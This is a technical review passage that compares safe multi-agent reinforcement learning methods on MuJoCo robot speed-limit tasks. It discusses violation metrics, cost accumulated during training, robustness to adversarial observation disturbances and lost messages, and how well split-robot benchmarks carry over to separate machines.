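MACPO's cost on Ant 4×2 averaged 23.6 across three runs, with a standard deviation of 6.0. At least one run must have ended above the limit of 25, because otherwise the standard deviation could have been at most 2.4. By the same reasoning, at least one CA-MAMBA run on Ant 2×4 must have ended above 25, since its cost averaged 17.4 with a standard deviation of 15.1. MACPO's two HalfCheetah runs must have ended near 19 and 25.

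An engineer deploys one trained team, so the number of runs that met the cost limit is more useful than the mean cost over three runs. A paper can report both in the same table cell.

Averages within a run hide violations too. Suppose nine evaluation episodes cost 10 each and the tenth costs 150. The mean is 24, which meets a limit of 25. Two further measures reveal the bad episode. With $C_e$ as the cost of episode $e$ and $d$ as the limit, they are

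$$V = \text{number of episodes with } C_e > d, \qquad E = \sum_e \max(0,\ C_e - d)$$

Here $V$, the number of violations, is 1, and $E$, their total size, is 125. Low-cost episodes cannot offset high-cost ones in either measure.

On the speed-limit tasks, Co2PO's average cost met the limit, but many of its evaluation episodes exceeded it.

Estimating how often a policy violates the limit takes many episodes. Shmueli and Shperberg's scores for CA-MAMBA average the last 5,000 steps of each run, or about five full-length episodes, which is enough for only a rough mean. If five episodes in a row meet the limit, the true violation rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim that fewer than 1% of episodes exceed the limit takes about 300 episodes without a violation. These should be fresh episodes run with the final policy, because even late in training the policy still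 explores randomly and changes between episodes.

### Cost during training

Final scores also don't show how a method behaved earlier in training. On Ant 2×4, CA-MAMBA's average cost had reached 83 after 800,000 steps, though its final cost of 17.4 suggests that it respects its limit.

The total over the million training steps was roughly 23,000, or about 23 per episode if every episode ran its full length, which is just inside the limit of 25. Yet the excess $E$ over the same period was about 14,500, most of it between 600,000 and 900,000 steps. The robot hardly moved in many early episodes, which kept the average below the limit despite the long period of speeding.

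MACPO had almost no excess in its first million steps on this task and was much safer per step than CA-MAMBA at the start. Over its full 10 million steps, however, it accumulated a total cost of about 93,000, four times CA-MAMBA's total, and ended with a lower reward. Which method is safer to train therefore depends on whether total cost or per-step safety early in training matters more.

Neither number matters much in a simulator. On a real robot, the excess may be the most important figure in the evaluation, and it is also the one that published tables most often omit. A robot can recover from speeding, but hitting a wall during training may damage it too badly to run the next episode.

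### Scores of later methods

Zhao and colleagues tested MAFOCOPS, which replaces MACPO's second-order step with ordinary gradient steps, on the obstacle versions of Ant, HalfCheetah and ManyAgent Ant, and report that it outperformed MACPO. It also trains faster, so it is a reasonable first choice for someone who wants sequential updates without MACPO's matrix calculations. Its results belong in a separate table from the speed-limit scores because the cost in these tasks comes from obstacles.

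Scalable MAPPO-Lagrangian came close to ordinary MAPPO-Lagrangian on MuJoCo robots, but one robot is too small to show the communication savings the method is meant to bring.

Co2PO's results on the speed-limit tasks cannot be fairly added to the tables above, even though the robots and the limit are the same. Its MAPPO-Lagrangian baseline used its own starting multiplier and step size, while Shmueli and Shperberg used SafePO's settings. A reliable ranking would require one group to train every method with the same budget, limit and tuning effort.

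### Trained policies under disturbance

All the scores so far come from robots whose sensors work perfectly. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) tested trained policies, without changing them, by adding small, bounded errors to the observations of a few randomly chosen agents. The worst errors came from an adversary with access to the policies, the critics and the full state, which is more than an outsider would normally have.

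On the obstacle version of HalfCheetah, where each of six agents controls one joint, cost rose with the number of disturbed agents for all four methods tested: MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian, HASAC-Lag and WCMASAC. The last two are newer and learn from stored experience. HASAC-Lag penalizes average cost, while WCMASAC penalizes the worst cases. When an adversary used the critics to design the disturbances, cost rose but reward stayed largely intact. Random noise often made the robot's reward collapse when more agents were affected.

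The clearest numbers come from a different simulator, where six agents control two robot hands and incur a cost when one finger bends too far. The table compares undisturbed episodes with ones where three of the six agents received disturbed observations.

| Method | Reward, undisturbed | Cost, undisturbed | Cost, random noise | Reward, targeted disturbance | Cost, targeted disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
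| MACPO | 526 | 66.1 | 128.8 | 538 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 619 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 627 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 633 | 7.2 | 8.1 | 635 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 543 | 26.9 | 46.9 | 552 | 46.8 |

MAPPO-Lagrangian's policy had zero cost both in normal conditions and under random noise, so it would have passed a standard noise test, but its cost rose to 21.4 under the targeted disturbance. For MACPO and HASAC-Lag, random noise was about as harmful as the targeted disturbance. Penalizing the worst cases did not protect WCMASAC either, which suggests that the worst cases in its training data did not include faulty sensors.

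Under targeted disturbance, reward did not fall for any of the four methods, so an operator who watches only task performance would not notice a problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the critic's predicted cost with the measured cost, and treating normal reward with rising cost as a warning sign. They also propose training policies to tolerate small observation errors, although the evidence they cite comes from single agents.

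The paper derives an upper bound on the extra cost over one step that grows in proportion to the size of the disturbance and to the square of the number of disturbed agents. Real costs may grow more slowly, but the bound is a reason to test several faulty agents at once, since their effects on a shared body may not simply add up.

Lost messages are a more ordinary disturbance. CA-MAMBA's agents normally exchange information before they act. Shmueli and Shperberg trained a version that learned its simulator and policy with messages but acted without them in every real episode. On the two Ant tasks, the change in reward was within the variation between runs. On HalfCheetah, average reward fell from 2,527 to 982 and average cost rose from 16.6 to 64.4, well above the limit, though results varied enormously across the three runs. A team that depends on communication can therefore lose both performance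 and safety when communication fails, which tests on the Ant tasks alone would not have shown.

### One robot split among agents

The MuJoCo tasks are a hard test of coordination because they divide a single robot among several agents. Each joint affects the whole robot, so simultaneous updates can easily conflict. A method that fails to coordinate two halves of a HalfCheetah will probably also fail with two machines that hold the same load.

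Success on these tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agents may have far more information than separate robots would. Shmueli and Shperberg describe each agent as observing only its own joints, but they list observations of 29 numbers for Ant 2×4, 31 for Ant 4×2 and 19 for HalfCheetah 2×3. The standard Ant task describes the entire robot with 27 numbers, and the standard HalfCheetah task uses 17. Adding one number per agent, to identify the agents, gives exactly 29, 31 and 19. If that is how these observations arise, every agent sees the whole robot, whereas warehouse robots rarely know the exact position and speed of every teammate.

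The tasks also leave out several problems that arise with separate machines. The agents cannot collide with each other, drift out of radio range, or fail one at a time while the others continue. They share one torso, which produces a single cost, so the tasks cannot test whether a method attributes that cost to the right agent. A single controller could also drive all eight joints of an Ant, so that task does not require multiple agents. However, this makes it possible to measure how much dividing the control hurts performance, by training a single-agent method under the same limit.

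The number of agents does not measure difficulty either. After 10 million steps under the limit of 25, both older methods earned more reward on the Ant with four agents than with two (61% more for MACPO and 18% more for MAPPO-Lagrangian), although the threshold speed for four agents was slightly lower. An Ant can also have at most eight agents, one per joint, so results on these robots cannot show how a method behaves with fifty vehicles.

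Good scores on these tasks may not carry over to separate robots. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both did poorly when Zheng and colleagues had three simulated robots push a load past an obstacle, although different tuning might have helped. For an engineer choosing a method for several machines, a small test with separate bodies, realistic sensors and an occasional lost message would be better evidence than a high score on Ant.
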